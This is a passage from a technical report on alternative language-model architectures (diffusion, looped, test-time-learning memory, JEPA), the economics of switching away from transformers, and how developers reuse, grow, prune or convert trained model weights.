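Mercury 3, which the start-up Inception released in October 2026, may be larger. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* says only that it is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury, and reports a speed of 1,068 tokens per second. In the company's tests, it beat GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which are built for speed and are not their makers' most capable models. Constantin's *Inception's Mercury 3* (2026) notes that no outside group had published a test of the model. Inception made a similar claim for Mercury 2 in February,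 but Gemini 3 Flash, though much slower to answer, scored higher on five of the six tests in The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*.

Diffusion models have also needed more compute to train than autoregressive models. *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) cites a 2023 measurement in which a diffusion model needed 64 times as much compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same prediction error. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) cites later factors of 16, 20 and 23 for different kinds of diffusion, and claims to be the first to lower the factor of 16 substantially. It also cites evidence that masked diffusion eventually overtakes autoregressive training when developers have little data and repeat it many times.

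The gap looks smaller on benchmarks. Zhu, Xu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter diffusion model from scratch on 23.5 trillion tokens, about 65% as many as Qwen3 used. Its scores approached those of the Qwen3 model of the same size on several tests. Better training data could account for some of that, since the two models were trained on different text.

Diffusion changes the training task and the order in which a model generates text, but developers can still choose the layers. Nearly all diffusion language models use transformer blocks. *DiffuMamba* (2025) replaced them with Mamba layers in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which ran 3.5 times as fast as the transformer version on 16,000-token texts.

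### Looped models and latent reasoning

A looped model sends a text through the same group of layers several times before it predicts a token. *LoopRPT* (2026) writes this as

h⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ᵏ⁾, x), for k = 0, …, K − 1,

where x is the text so far, h is the model's internal state, f is the shared group of layers and K is the number of loops. A group of 24 layers that runs four times needs as much arithmetic as 96 ordinary layers but has a quarter of the weights. Looping therefore saves memory capacity. It doesn't save arithmetic, and in decoding the chip may have to read the same weights again in every loop unless they fit into the small memory next to its arithmetic units.

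Looping also offers an alternative to reasoning in words. Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps and read them back, which lengthens the transcript and requires the model to express each step in tokens. One token carries at most about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, though a network can reliably use only part of that. In latent reasoning, a model reasons by updating such vectors, so nobody can read the steps as they would read text.

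The largest published experiments are small by commercial standards. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two looped transformers called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. They report that these matched conventional models with up to 12 billion parameters. According to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), the looped models that research groups have released range from 1 to 3.5 billion parameters. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) mentions even smaller recurrent networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Success on structured puzzles is weak evidence of how well these networks would do on general language tasks.

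In theory, a user could get better answers to hard questions by running more loops. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) calls this unreliable in current models. Each loop's output feeds into the next, so an error can fade or grow with each pass. Some designs, including Ouro, feed in the prompt only once, while others feed it in again at every loop.

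### Memory that learns during use

Some language models already learn a little while they read. *Federated Nested Learning* (2026) shows that the delta rule, which updates the running matrix S in many hybrids, is a step of gradient descent, the method that also trains a network's weights. When the layer reads a key k and a value v, the error of its memory is ½‖Sk − v‖². The gradient of this error is (Sk − v)kᵀ, and a step of size η against it gives

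S + η(v − Sk)kᵀ,

which is the delta rule with η as the strength of the update.

Titans, which Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024, uses a small neural network as its memory instead of a single matrix. It updates this network's weights while the model reads, so the network learns to return the right value for each key. *Decision Titan* (2026) describes the result as a combination of this method, known as test-time training, and a transformer. *Memoir* (2026) lists several successors. One of them, nested learning, treats a whole model as a set of learning processes that update at different rates, so there is no sharp line between training a model and using it.

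*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon et al., 2025) reports one of the largest tests. Its models had 3 billion parameters, were trained on 164 billion tokens, and combined sliding-window attention with feed-forward weights that kept changing during use. Their prediction error improved with longer texts in the same way as a full-attention transformer's, and they were 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. They were much worse at finding exact details, as one would expect of a memory that compresses the text.

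Independent work on Titans has given mixed results. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt it from its description because there was no public code. Their version did not always beat established methods, which they attribute to splitting the input into chunks, but adding the memory consistently improved on attention alone. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) trained a very small Titans on 10 to 50 facts. The model fitted all of them but could freely recall only 0 to 40%. Because that paper promotes a rival method and tested only a very small model, its results are weak evidence of what a large version could do.

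A learned memory also makes batching harder, because memory weights adapted to one conversation are useless in another. The chip must therefore store and read a separate set of weights for each user, as it does with a KV cache, though the set doesn't grow as the text gets longer.

### Predicting representations

The Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), proposed by the AI researcher Yann LeCun in 2022, departs furthest from language modelling. An encoder turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a vector. A predictor then estimates the vector of what comes next, given an action. The model doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as flickering light.

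The model could succeed at this task without learning anything if the encoder gave every observation the same vector, because the predictor would then always be right. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes two remedies for this "collapse". Developers can add a penalty that keeps the vectors varied, or compute the targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. To plan, the software tries a sequence of actions, measures how far the predicted vector is from the goal's vector, and repeatedly adjusts the actions to reduce that distance.

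V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, has a transformer encoder with about a billion parameters. Meta trained the encoder on more than a million hours of video and then trained a predictor, also a transformer, on 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm using the model could then pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in the training data. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with 4 minutes for a method that predicts pixels. That is still slow for a robot, and *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* calls the performance of such planners promising but limited.

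JEPA models do not yet compete for the writing and programming tasks that language-model companies make their money from, so an efficiency advantage over pixel prediction won't displace the transformer there. They may become components of other systems. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes a system that feeds JEPA's visual representations into an existing robot model through attention layers.

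| Design | What changes | Largest model with a published size | Transformer blocks inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Many tokens per pass, in no fixed order | 100 billion parameters (LLaDA2.0-flash) | Usually; DiffuMamba uses Mamba layers |
| Looped | The same layers run repeatedly | About 3.5 billion | Yes |
| Learned memory | Some weights change during use | 3 billion (Tandon and colleagues) | Usually, with attention over recent text |
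| JEPA | Predicts vectors instead of tokens or pixels | About 1 billion (V-JEPA 2's encoder) | In V-JEPA 2, yes; the method allows other networks |

Any of these designs could still use attention heads that search stored entries, but the heads might behave differently. In a diffusion model, for example, a head could copy a name from a later sentence into an earlier gap, which an induction head in an autoregressive model cannot do.

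### Increasing returns and the hardware lottery

A new design has to compete with one that thousands of engineers have spent years improving. The economist W. Brian Arthur analysed this kind of contest in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). His models assume increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

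In one of his examples, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B. A's payoff rises by 1 with every ten adoptions of A, and B's rises by 3 with every ten adoptions of B. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A slightly better for the second, who also chooses it, and so on. With 30 adoptions each, both technologies would have a payoff of 13, and with more adoptions B's would be higher. Nobody adopts B, because the early adopters would have to accept a lower payoff for the benefit of later ones.

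In general, if both technologies gain r from each adoption, a newcomer chooses B only when

b − a > r(n_A − n_B),

where a and b are the payoffs before any adoption and n_A and n_B are the numbers of adopters so far. The longer A has been ahead, the larger B's own advantage has to be.

Computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Their central ideas were decades old by 2012, but the networks became practical only when people ran them on graphics processors, which were designed for video games. Hooker notes that one team needed 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team did it with two such cores and four graphics processors.

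Transformers have an advantage on current chips, which are fastest at multiplying large matrices, because that is most of what a transformer does. Manufacturers also plan new chips around the models that customers already run. Developers had to adapt linear attention to this hardware. Their software processes text in chunks largely because that turns a step-by-step update into large matrix multiplications.

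Some companies have designed chips for transformers alone. Etched, an American start-up, announced one called Sohu in 2024 and said it would be much faster than Nvidia's chips because it gives up the ability to run other kinds of network, such as LSTMs. Etched argued that once companies spend $10 billion on inference, a 1% improvement pays for a custom chip. If customers bought many such chips, they would have a strong reason to keep using transformers. But companies that build these chips are betting that the transformer design will stay the same for years. Since Sohu's announcement, Qwen and Kimi have adopted linear-attention layers, which may not run well on a chip with fixed support for standard attention.

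Software matters almost as much. *Taming the Memory Footprint Crisis* (2025) lists some of the tools built for autoregressive transformers. FlashAttention computes attention with fewer trips to memory, PagedAttention stops KV caches from wasting space, and continuous batching lets new requests join a batch that is already running. A new design starts without equivalents, so its first speed measurements may understate how fast it could run. Some of the existing software can be adapted, as *Sangam* (2026) does to serve diffusion models.

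Training recipes transfer even less reliably. Zhu, Xu and colleagues trained many small diffusion models to find the best settings, then compared those settings with a published rule for autoregressive models. At 10²⁰ operations, the best batch size for diffusion was 3.43 million tokens, while the autoregressive rule gives 1.02 million. Diffusion probably needs larger batches because the model learns only from the hidden tokens, about half of each batch. A team that tried diffusion with its usual autoregressive settings would use less than a third of the best batch size and might conclude that the design was worse than it is.

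Much of this knowledge is unpublished. Engineers learn from large training runs which warning signs matter when the error suddenly jumps and which faults they can ignore. With a different architecture, they have to relearn some of this on runs that cost millions of dollars.

Bie and colleagues say that diffusion models trained from scratch lag largely because they have smaller training sets and less mature infrastructure. That can't be the whole explanation, because the factor of 16 came from an experiment in which both kinds of model had similar transformer layers and learned from the same text. The recent claim to have lowered that factor suggests that training recipes explain part of it.

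### Why small gains often vanish at scale

Developers test new designs on small models first, and many of the gains disappear in large ones. Tay and colleagues compared ten designs in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) and found that the best design at one scale was not always the best at another.

One cause is a difference in scaling exponents, the same effect that made the transformer's lead over the LSTM grow. Suppose a new design needs half as much compute as the old one in tests at 10²⁰ operations, but the old design's exponent is 10% larger. The saving, which starts as a factor of 2, then falls in proportion to C^(−0.1), where C is compute. At 10²⁵ operations, 100,000 times as much compute, it has shrunk by a factor of about 3.2, so the new design needs about 1.6 times as much compute as the old one.

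Chance produces some of these disappointments. If a team tests 100 changes that have no effect, and random variation between runs is about 1%, the best of them will look about 2.5% better than the original. Researchers also tend to put more effort into tuning their own design than the one they compare it with.

Large models can also learn from data what small models need built into their design. In the hybrids that Qiao and colleagues trained, the choice of efficient layer mattered mostly early in training. Other weaknesses appear only at scale, as MiniMax reported for multi-step reasoning in its linear-attention hybrids. Developers thus have good reasons to distrust small experiments, but the large experiments needed to test a new design reliably make switching expensive.

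### A switching decision

A simple calculation shows how large an advantage has to be. Suppose a developer spends B dollars a year on serving a model and will use it for T years. A new design would save a share s of that cost, but it fails with probability p, in which case the developer goes back to the old one. Switching costs K either way. The expected gain is

(1 − p)·s·B·T − K.

With B = $10 billion, T = 1, K = $1 billion and p = 0.3, a 20% saving gives an expected gain of 0.7 × $2 billion − $1 billion = $0.4 billion. A 10% saving gives an expected loss of $0.3 billion. The developer breaks even at about 14%.

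| Serving cost per year | Switching cost | Expected gain from a 10% saving | Expected gain from a 20% saving | Break-even saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 billion | −$0.3 billion | +$0.4 billion | 14.3% |
| $30 billion | $1 billion | +$1.1 billion | +$3.2 billion | 4.8% |
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | +$0.2 billion | +$0.9 billion | 7.1% |

Switching to a new design becomes more attractive as serving budgets grow, because much of the cost of new kernels and test runs doesn't depend on how many customers the model has. Anthropic's spending on compute has risen steeply, which suggests that serving budgets are growing fast, although that spending also includes training.

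Automated kernel writing would lower the switching cost, as in the last row, and perhaps the risk of failure. Some early evidence comes from Inception, which has an interest in the result. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, reports the company's claim that swarms of Mercury 3 agents made the model 16% faster than its engineers had. But agents can also improve transformers. A 16% speedup there would cut a $10 billion serving bill to about $8.6 billion, so a further 10% saving would be worth less. New designs probably benefit more, since people have already found most of the easy improvements to transformer kernels.

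Developers can also test a design before committing to it. If $0.1 billion of the switching cost paid for a pilot that always showed whether the design would work, the developer would spend the other $0.9 billion only on designs that do. A 20% saving would then have an expected gain of $0.67 billion, and a 10% saving would nearly break even. Real pilots are less informative, for the same reasons that small-scale gains vanish at larger scales.

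The calculation leaves out capability. If the new design produced less capable models and so lost customers worth $1 billion a year, that loss would cancel out a 10% saving even if everything else went well. But switching is easier to justify for a developer that expects to use the design for several generations of models, because it can spread the switching cost over all of them.

### How strong is the lock-in?

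Under these assumptions, lock-in blocks modest improvements but not a design that halves the cost. The move from LSTMs to transformers also suggests that the barrier is not very high. In 2016 Google moved its translation service to LSTMs, which then had optimised kernels and many experienced users. The transformer appeared the next year, and by 2020 the leading language models, such as GPT-3, were all transformers.

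The transformer's replacement of recurrent networks is a weaker precedent than it looks. Companies had invested far less in recurrent networks than they have in transformers today. The transformer also suited the hardware of the time better than the LSTM did, because a chip could train it on all the tokens of a text in parallel. The hardware lottery therefore favoured the new design in 2017, whereas diffusion in a busy data centre and memories that differ between users make worse use of current serving methods.

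The spread of hybrids is more recent evidence. Linear-attention and state-space layers appeared in a third of the 2026 releases in Tan and colleagues' list, even though standard attention had better software throughout. Customers are not much of an obstacle either. Inception offers Mercury 3 through the same programming interface as OpenAI's models, so a company can try it without rewriting its software.

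Hybrids were easier to adopt than most other designs because replacing only some of the layers made switching cheaper and less risky. Looped transformers have a similar advantage because they reuse ordinary layers and kernels. A design that required new chips, serving software and training methods all at once would have to offer a much larger saving, and its developers would have to show that saving in a very large model before anyone had built the tools to train one cheaply.

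## Are new models trained from scratch or built from earlier ones?

Published records suggest that developers typically pretrain a base model from random weights, build several releases on it, and then start again. A version number doesn't show whether a release came from a new pretraining run, a continuation of an old run on more text, or only another round of post-training. A new model inherits weights from an earlier one unless the developer started again from random weights.

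### DeepSeek's models since V3

In 2024, DeepSeek pretrained V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. It then built both R1 and V3.1 from V3's base weights. For V3.1, released in August 2025, DeepSeek trained the V3 base on another 839 billion tokens, including many long documents.

V3.2, from December 2025, was also built from its predecessor. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek took a saved copy of the V3.1 base weights and added the small indexer that its sparse attention needs. DeepSeek froze all the other weights and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to predict which earlier tokens the existing attention heads would attend to most. It then trained the whole model with sparse attention on another 943.7 billion tokens. An experimental version scored about as well as V3.1 on standard tests. Together,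 V3.1 and V3.2 added about 1.8 trillion training tokens, or 12% of the number used to train V3 originally.

DeepSeek almost certainly trained its V4 models from scratch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports pretraining the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion. Its description of pretraining mentions no earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), although it never uses the phrase "from scratch". The training schedule also looks like that of a new model, since it starts with 4,000-token texts and full attention, and introduces sparse attention only later.

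DeepSeek kept much else from V3. V4 has the same tokenizer apart from a few special tokens, a similar mixture-of-experts design, and a training corpus that extends the old one. V4-Pro has the same number of layers and the same vector length as V3. *DeepSeek V4* (2026), an independent technical summary, attributes all of V4-Pro's growth in parameters to more and larger experts. V4's design is therefore closely based on V3's, though its weights were probably not derived from V3's.

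DeepSeek's version numbers after V4 are misleading. The company later improved V4-Flash largely through new fine-tuning, without changing its architecture or size, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. In September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, whose name suggests another small update, but which has a new architecture and was pretrained with new methods. The company says it used 45 trillion pretraining tokens, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. V4-Flash's weights would not have fitted the new model without alteration, because V4-Flash has 43 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, whereas vLLM's guide *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 for the new model.

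| Model | Starting weights | Tokens of pretraining added |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | Random | 14.8 trillion |
| V3.1 | V3 base | 0.84 trillion |
| V3.2 | V3.1 base | 0.95 trillion |
| V4-Flash | Probably random | 32 trillion |
| V4-Pro | Probably random | 33 trillion |
| V4.1-Flash | Probably random | 45 trillion |

### Kimi from K2 to K3

*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot AI pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. K2.5 followed in early 2026 and can also process images. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) argues for mixing images into pretraining early and in small proportions, whereas developers have usually added them late, to a finished text model. According to its model card, K2.5 was still built from the K2 base model, which Moonshot AI continued pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images.

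This continuation was about as long as K2's original pretraining, so building on an earlier model does not always save much compute. Such long retraining also makes it less certain that the new model will inherit the earlier one's mechanisms. A few billion tokens at a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) will probably leave most of them in place, but fifteen trillion tokens could replace many of them, even though training starts from the earlier model's weights.

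It is less clear whether K3, from July 2026, contains any weights from K2. The two differ in nearly every dimension. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters and more than twice as many experts per layer. SemiAnalysis also lists two additional experts that process every token, while K2 has one. Most of K3's layers use linear attention, while K2 has only 61 layers, all with full attention. Moonshot AI could have enlarged and converted K2, but it would still have had to create most of K3's weights from scratch, so it more likely started a new training run.

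### What the closed laboratories disclose

Google has given the clearest statements. In the November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, it said the model was not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. Three months later, in the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, it named Gemini 3 Pro as the basis. Like DeepSeek, Google built a new base and then derived a version from it.

OpenAI and Anthropic rarely say which of their models share a base. SemiAnalysis reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. If this outside report is correct, most of the progress in OpenAI's main releases over those 18 months came from post-training. Neither company has disclosed the ancestry of its current models, so the evidence that developers alternate between reusing a base and training a new one comes mostly from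 Google and from developers that publish their weights.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Developers outside the large laboratories usually build on existing models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. They built family trees from the entries in which uploaders can name the model theirs comes from. Derived models include fine-tuned versions, copies stored in fewer bits, adapters (small sets of added weights) and merges of several models.

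IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own, and both were fine-tuned versions.

To measure resemblance, Laufer and colleagues treated as each model's DNA the record that lists details such as its licence, languages and task. They counted the terms in each record, gave rare terms more weight, and compared pairs of fine-tuned models. Models in the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. But on average, two models with the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent.

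Sibling models on Hugging Face resemble each other more than their parent, which is the opposite of what random mutation would produce. Suppose a parent's record has ten entries and each child changes two at random. Each child shares eight entries with the parent, but the two children share only about 6.4 with each other. If both children instead make the same two changes, they share all ten with each other and still only eight with the parent. The changes on Hugging Face must therefore tend in the same direction.

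Of the roughly 320,000 parent–child model pairs with recorded licences, about 15% had different licences. Most of these changes were from restrictive to permissive licences, and some appeared to breach the parent's terms. Derived models also listed fewer languages than their parents, with a drift towards English. Their documentation was about half as long, and about 30% of it contained a phrase such as "automatically generated". These changes belong to the transmission term of the Price equation, which is separate from selection, so the traits can spread without being selected for.

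These traits are labels and documentation, not mechanisms, and the study covers public derivatives. It shows that people reuse open weights on an enormous scale, but it doesn't measure how often frontier developers pretrain a model from random weights.

A model's weights also contain evidence of which model it was built from. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face lacked information about their origin, and tried to recover it from the weights. In a test family of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of links between them in the family tree. Fine-tuning evidently changes the weights only slightly.

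Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, looked for inheritance in models' behaviour. Fine-tuning a model raises the probability it gives to its training examples, and they found that models derived from the fine-tuned model still show this increase. By testing models on the original training examples, they identified the right parent 74% of the time in 25 small model families built for the study. Guessing would have been right at most 17% of the time. They also cite evidence that models inherit faults. Adversarial prompts optimised against a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts optimised against an unrelated model.

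### Why developers keep old weights, and why they discard them

Reusing an earlier model takes less compute and time than training a new one from scratch. By the 6ND rule, which leaves out the query–key comparisons, the continued pretraining behind V3.2 took about 2.1 × 10²³ operations, while V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴, or 46 times as many. A company that wants a model to be better at programming within a few months can achieve this through post-training, without risking a failed pretraining run.

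However, reusing old weights can't save more compute than was used to train them. V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so even a perfect transfer to V4-Pro would have saved only about a third of the new run. If a company uses ten times as much compute for each generation as for the last, the saving is at most 10%. It is smaller still if the new training text is better, because the same amount of compute achieves less on worse text. Rapid growth in training compute therefore encourages developers to start from scratch, and reuse would become more attractive if that growth slowed.

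Copying an earlier model's weights is harder when the new model is a different size, because every weight matrix has fixed dimensions. But wanting a different size can also be a developer's reason for starting from scratch. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters, about a third as many as V3.2, and takes much less computation to run. DeepSeek could not have reached that size simply by training V3 further. V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most of the benchmarks in *DeepSeek-V4*, though not on some tests of programming and mathematics.

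A new tokenizer also makes an earlier model harder to reuse. The model has a learned vector for each entry in its vocabulary, and its layers have adapted to the way the old tokenizer splits text. If the new tokenizer splits "unhappiness" differently, the model has to learn new vectors and new ways of combining them. DeepSeek kept its tokenizer for V4, so this cannot have been its reason for training that model from scratch.

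Developers may also want a different mixture of training text. Towards the end of pretraining, they lower the learning rate so that the model's weights settle. V4-Pro's rate fell from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, and DeepSeek used only 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ for most of V3.2's continued pretraining. A model learns new material slowly at such low rates. Raising the rate speeds up learning but can damage what the model learned earlier.

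This obstacle can be overcome. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim and colleagues raised the learning rate again, lowered it gradually and mixed some of the old text into the new. Models with up to 10 billion parameters then did about as well, on average, as models trained from scratch on the old and new text together, while using less compute. K2.5 suggests that a similar approach can work for a trillion parameters, although Moonshot AI has not published a version trained from scratch for comparison.

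### OpenAI Five and Rerun

Directly comparing years of reuse with a fresh start would be too expensive for a frontier language model. OpenAI made the comparison with a much smaller network that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five compete. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how this system, OpenAI Five, trained for ten months while its designers kept changing both the network and the game.

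The system makes about 20,000 decisions in a match, which lasts about 45 minutes. The final network had about 159 million parameters, most of them in a single LSTM layer. Five copies with the same weights controlled the five players on a team. The network trained by reinforcement learning, playing 80% of its matches against its current self and 20% against older versions.

About every two weeks, the engineers wanted to add an item or action, give the network more information, or adapt to a new release of the game. Training from scratch each time would have been prohibitive. Instead, they transferred the old weights to the changed network, a process they called surgery. They aimed for the new network to start out playing exactly as well as the old one.

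The engineers can add units to an ordinary layer without changing the network's output by setting the new units' outgoing weights to zero. Suppose two units in a layer output 3 and 5, and a unit in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 1 and adds the results to get 11. The engineers add a third unit with random incoming weights, and it outputs 7. If its outgoing weight is zero, the next layer still computes 11. Training can then move that weight away from zero if the new unit is useful. Setting weights to zero also let the engineers add new information about the game without disturbing the network's play.

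The same method did not work when the engineers doubled the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units, which raised the parameter count from 44 million to 157 million. Because an LSTM's units feed back into each other, new units with random weights would have disrupted the old ones. If the new weights had all been zero, the new units would have been identical, and training could never have made them differ. The engineers therefore used random values small enough not to weaken the network's play noticeably.

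When the engineers let the network control a new action, they introduced it in a few matches and slowly increased the share to 100%, so that poor use of the action would not damage the rest of its strategy. After each surgery, they kept the learning rate at zero for several hours while the training software settled. Removing parts was harder than adding them, so the engineers left some obsolete inputs in place and fixed them at constant values.

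OpenAI completed more than twenty such surgeries, while other attempts failed. One of the successful surgeries adapted OpenAI Five to a new version of the game eight days before it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI Five then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that human players abandoned, which counted as wins.

OpenAI then trained a second network, called Rerun, from random weights, using the final design and the final version of the game from the start. Training took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five up to the championship match. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.) Rerun beat the final version of OpenAI Five in over 98% of games and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

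| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random, then more than twenty transplants | Random |
| Network and game | Changed throughout | Final versions only |
| Time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Compute for weight updates (petaflop/s-days) | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Result | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

The engineers could not have trained Rerun first, because its design relied on what they had learned while working on OpenAI Five, so Rerun doesn't show that surgery was a mistake. Berner and colleagues estimate that twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months, although in practice the team would have made fewer changes. Surgery also gave the team a strong player for testing features that matter only at a high level of skill.

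Rerun shows that inherited weights can limit a system's performance. It had the same design as OpenAI Five but started from random weights, and it reached a higher level of skill than the one at which OpenAI Five levelled off. The comparison can't isolate the cause, because OpenAI Five had also gone through many experiments with its training settings. Each approach was also run only once, and the compute figures leave out the machines that played the matches, which accounted for much of the cost.

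### Learning less from new material

Later experiments suggest one reason OpenAI Five levelled off. Neural networks can lose plasticity, meaning they become worse at learning new things after long training. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 tasks in succession, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. It classified 89% of images correctly on early tasks but only 77% on the last ones, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Resetting a few little-used units throughout training prevented most of the decline.

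Starting from an earlier model's weights can hurt performance even when the task stays the same. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020), Ash and Adams trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it. These networks learned the training images as well as networks trained on all the data from random weights, but did worse on new images. Shrinking the weights and adding a little noise to them before the second stage removed most of the disadvantage.

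Unlike these networks, language models predict the next token throughout pretraining, so a new corpus changes the task much less than a new pair of image classes or a new action in Dota 2 does. That may be why Ibrahim and colleagues could continue pretraining without a large penalty.

Very long pretraining can make a language model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. After the same instruction training, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to change. The model was small and trained on far more text than its size would normally justify, so the effect may appear in large models only after much more pretraining.

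### Growing, splitting and pruning a model

Developers can also reuse a trained model's weights in a model of a different size. The simplest way to make a transformer larger is to stack copies of its trained layers and continue training. In *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024), Du and colleagues made a 7-billion-parameter model this way. It reached the same prediction error after 194 billion tokens as a model trained from scratch did after 300 billion. Frontier training runs are about a hundred times as long, and it is uncertain how much of this advantage remains at that length.

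Upcycling turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts. The developer copies each feed-forward network several times and adds a router with random weights. If the router's weights for the chosen experts add up to one, the model at first computes exactly what it did before. With identical experts E and router weights gᵢ, the output is

Σ gᵢE(x) = E(x) Σ gᵢ = E(x).

The experts become useful only when further training makes them differ. Alibaba used this method to make a substantial commercial model, Qwen2-57B-A14B, from its 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.

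*Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki and colleagues, 2022) found that upcycled models clearly outperformed the originals after further training that used about half the original compute. But in *OLMoE* (2024), Muennighoff and colleagues upcycled a model that had already trained on 2 trillion tokens and compared it with a similar mixture of experts trained from random weights. The fresh model caught up after about 500 billion tokens and then moved ahead. One likely reason is that experts that start as copies continue to resemble each other, whereas randomly initialised experts can specialise from the beginning. Upcycling is therefore worthwhile when the developer has only enough compute for a short run.

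Pruning makes a smaller model from a larger one. The developer estimates how much each attention head, layer or unit contributes, removes those that contribute least, and retrains the rest, often on the large model's outputs. In *Sheared LLaMA* (2023), Xia and colleagues pruned a 7-billion-parameter model to 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The smaller models outperformed open models of similar size, using about 3% of the compute needed to train such models from scratch. Muralidharan and colleagues at Nvidia reported in 2024 that producing small models by pruning a 15-billion-parameter model took up to 40 times fewer training tokens per model than training each from scratch. Meta used pruning to make the smallest text models in its Llama 3.2 family.

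The savings depend on already having the large model, and a small model trained from scratch may match the pruned one if it gets enough training. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018), Liu and colleagues gave image classifiers of the pruned size random weights and a comparable training budget, and these usually did as well as the pruned networks or better. Pruning those classifiers was useful mainly for the smaller design, and the inherited weights contributed little. Language models cost far more to train, so developers are more likely to keep the pruned model than to train a new one until it catches up. The pruned model's attention heads then come directly from the larger model.

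## Can a new architecture take over an old model's weights?

A developer can replace some layers of a trained transformer with layers of a different kind and keep the other weights. Researchers call this architecture conversion, and Phi-Mamba was an early example. Conversion takes far less training than training a model from scratch, and the best converted models now score close to their originals on many tests. Recalling exact details from long texts has been the hardest ability to preserve.

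### How a conversion works

Most recent methods turn a transformer into a hybrid in four steps:

1. The developer chooses which layers keep full attention, often a quarter of them.
2. In the other layers, the developer replaces full attention with linear attention and copies the old query, key, value and output matrices into the new layers.
3. Training adjusts each new layer until its output resembles that of the attention layer it replaces.
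4. Training then adjusts the whole model until it makes nearly the same predictions as the original, and often continues on longer texts.

Copying the matrices makes sense because both kinds of layer compute queries, keys and values the same way and differ only in how they use them. Parts that full attention lacks, such as decay rates, usually start from random values. The order of the steps can vary. HALO, a method presented in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai and colleagues, 2026), trains a replacement for every attention layer before choosing which replacements to use.

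In the last step, the software compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token. If the original gives token x the probability p(x) and the hybrid gives it q(x), training reduces

D = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

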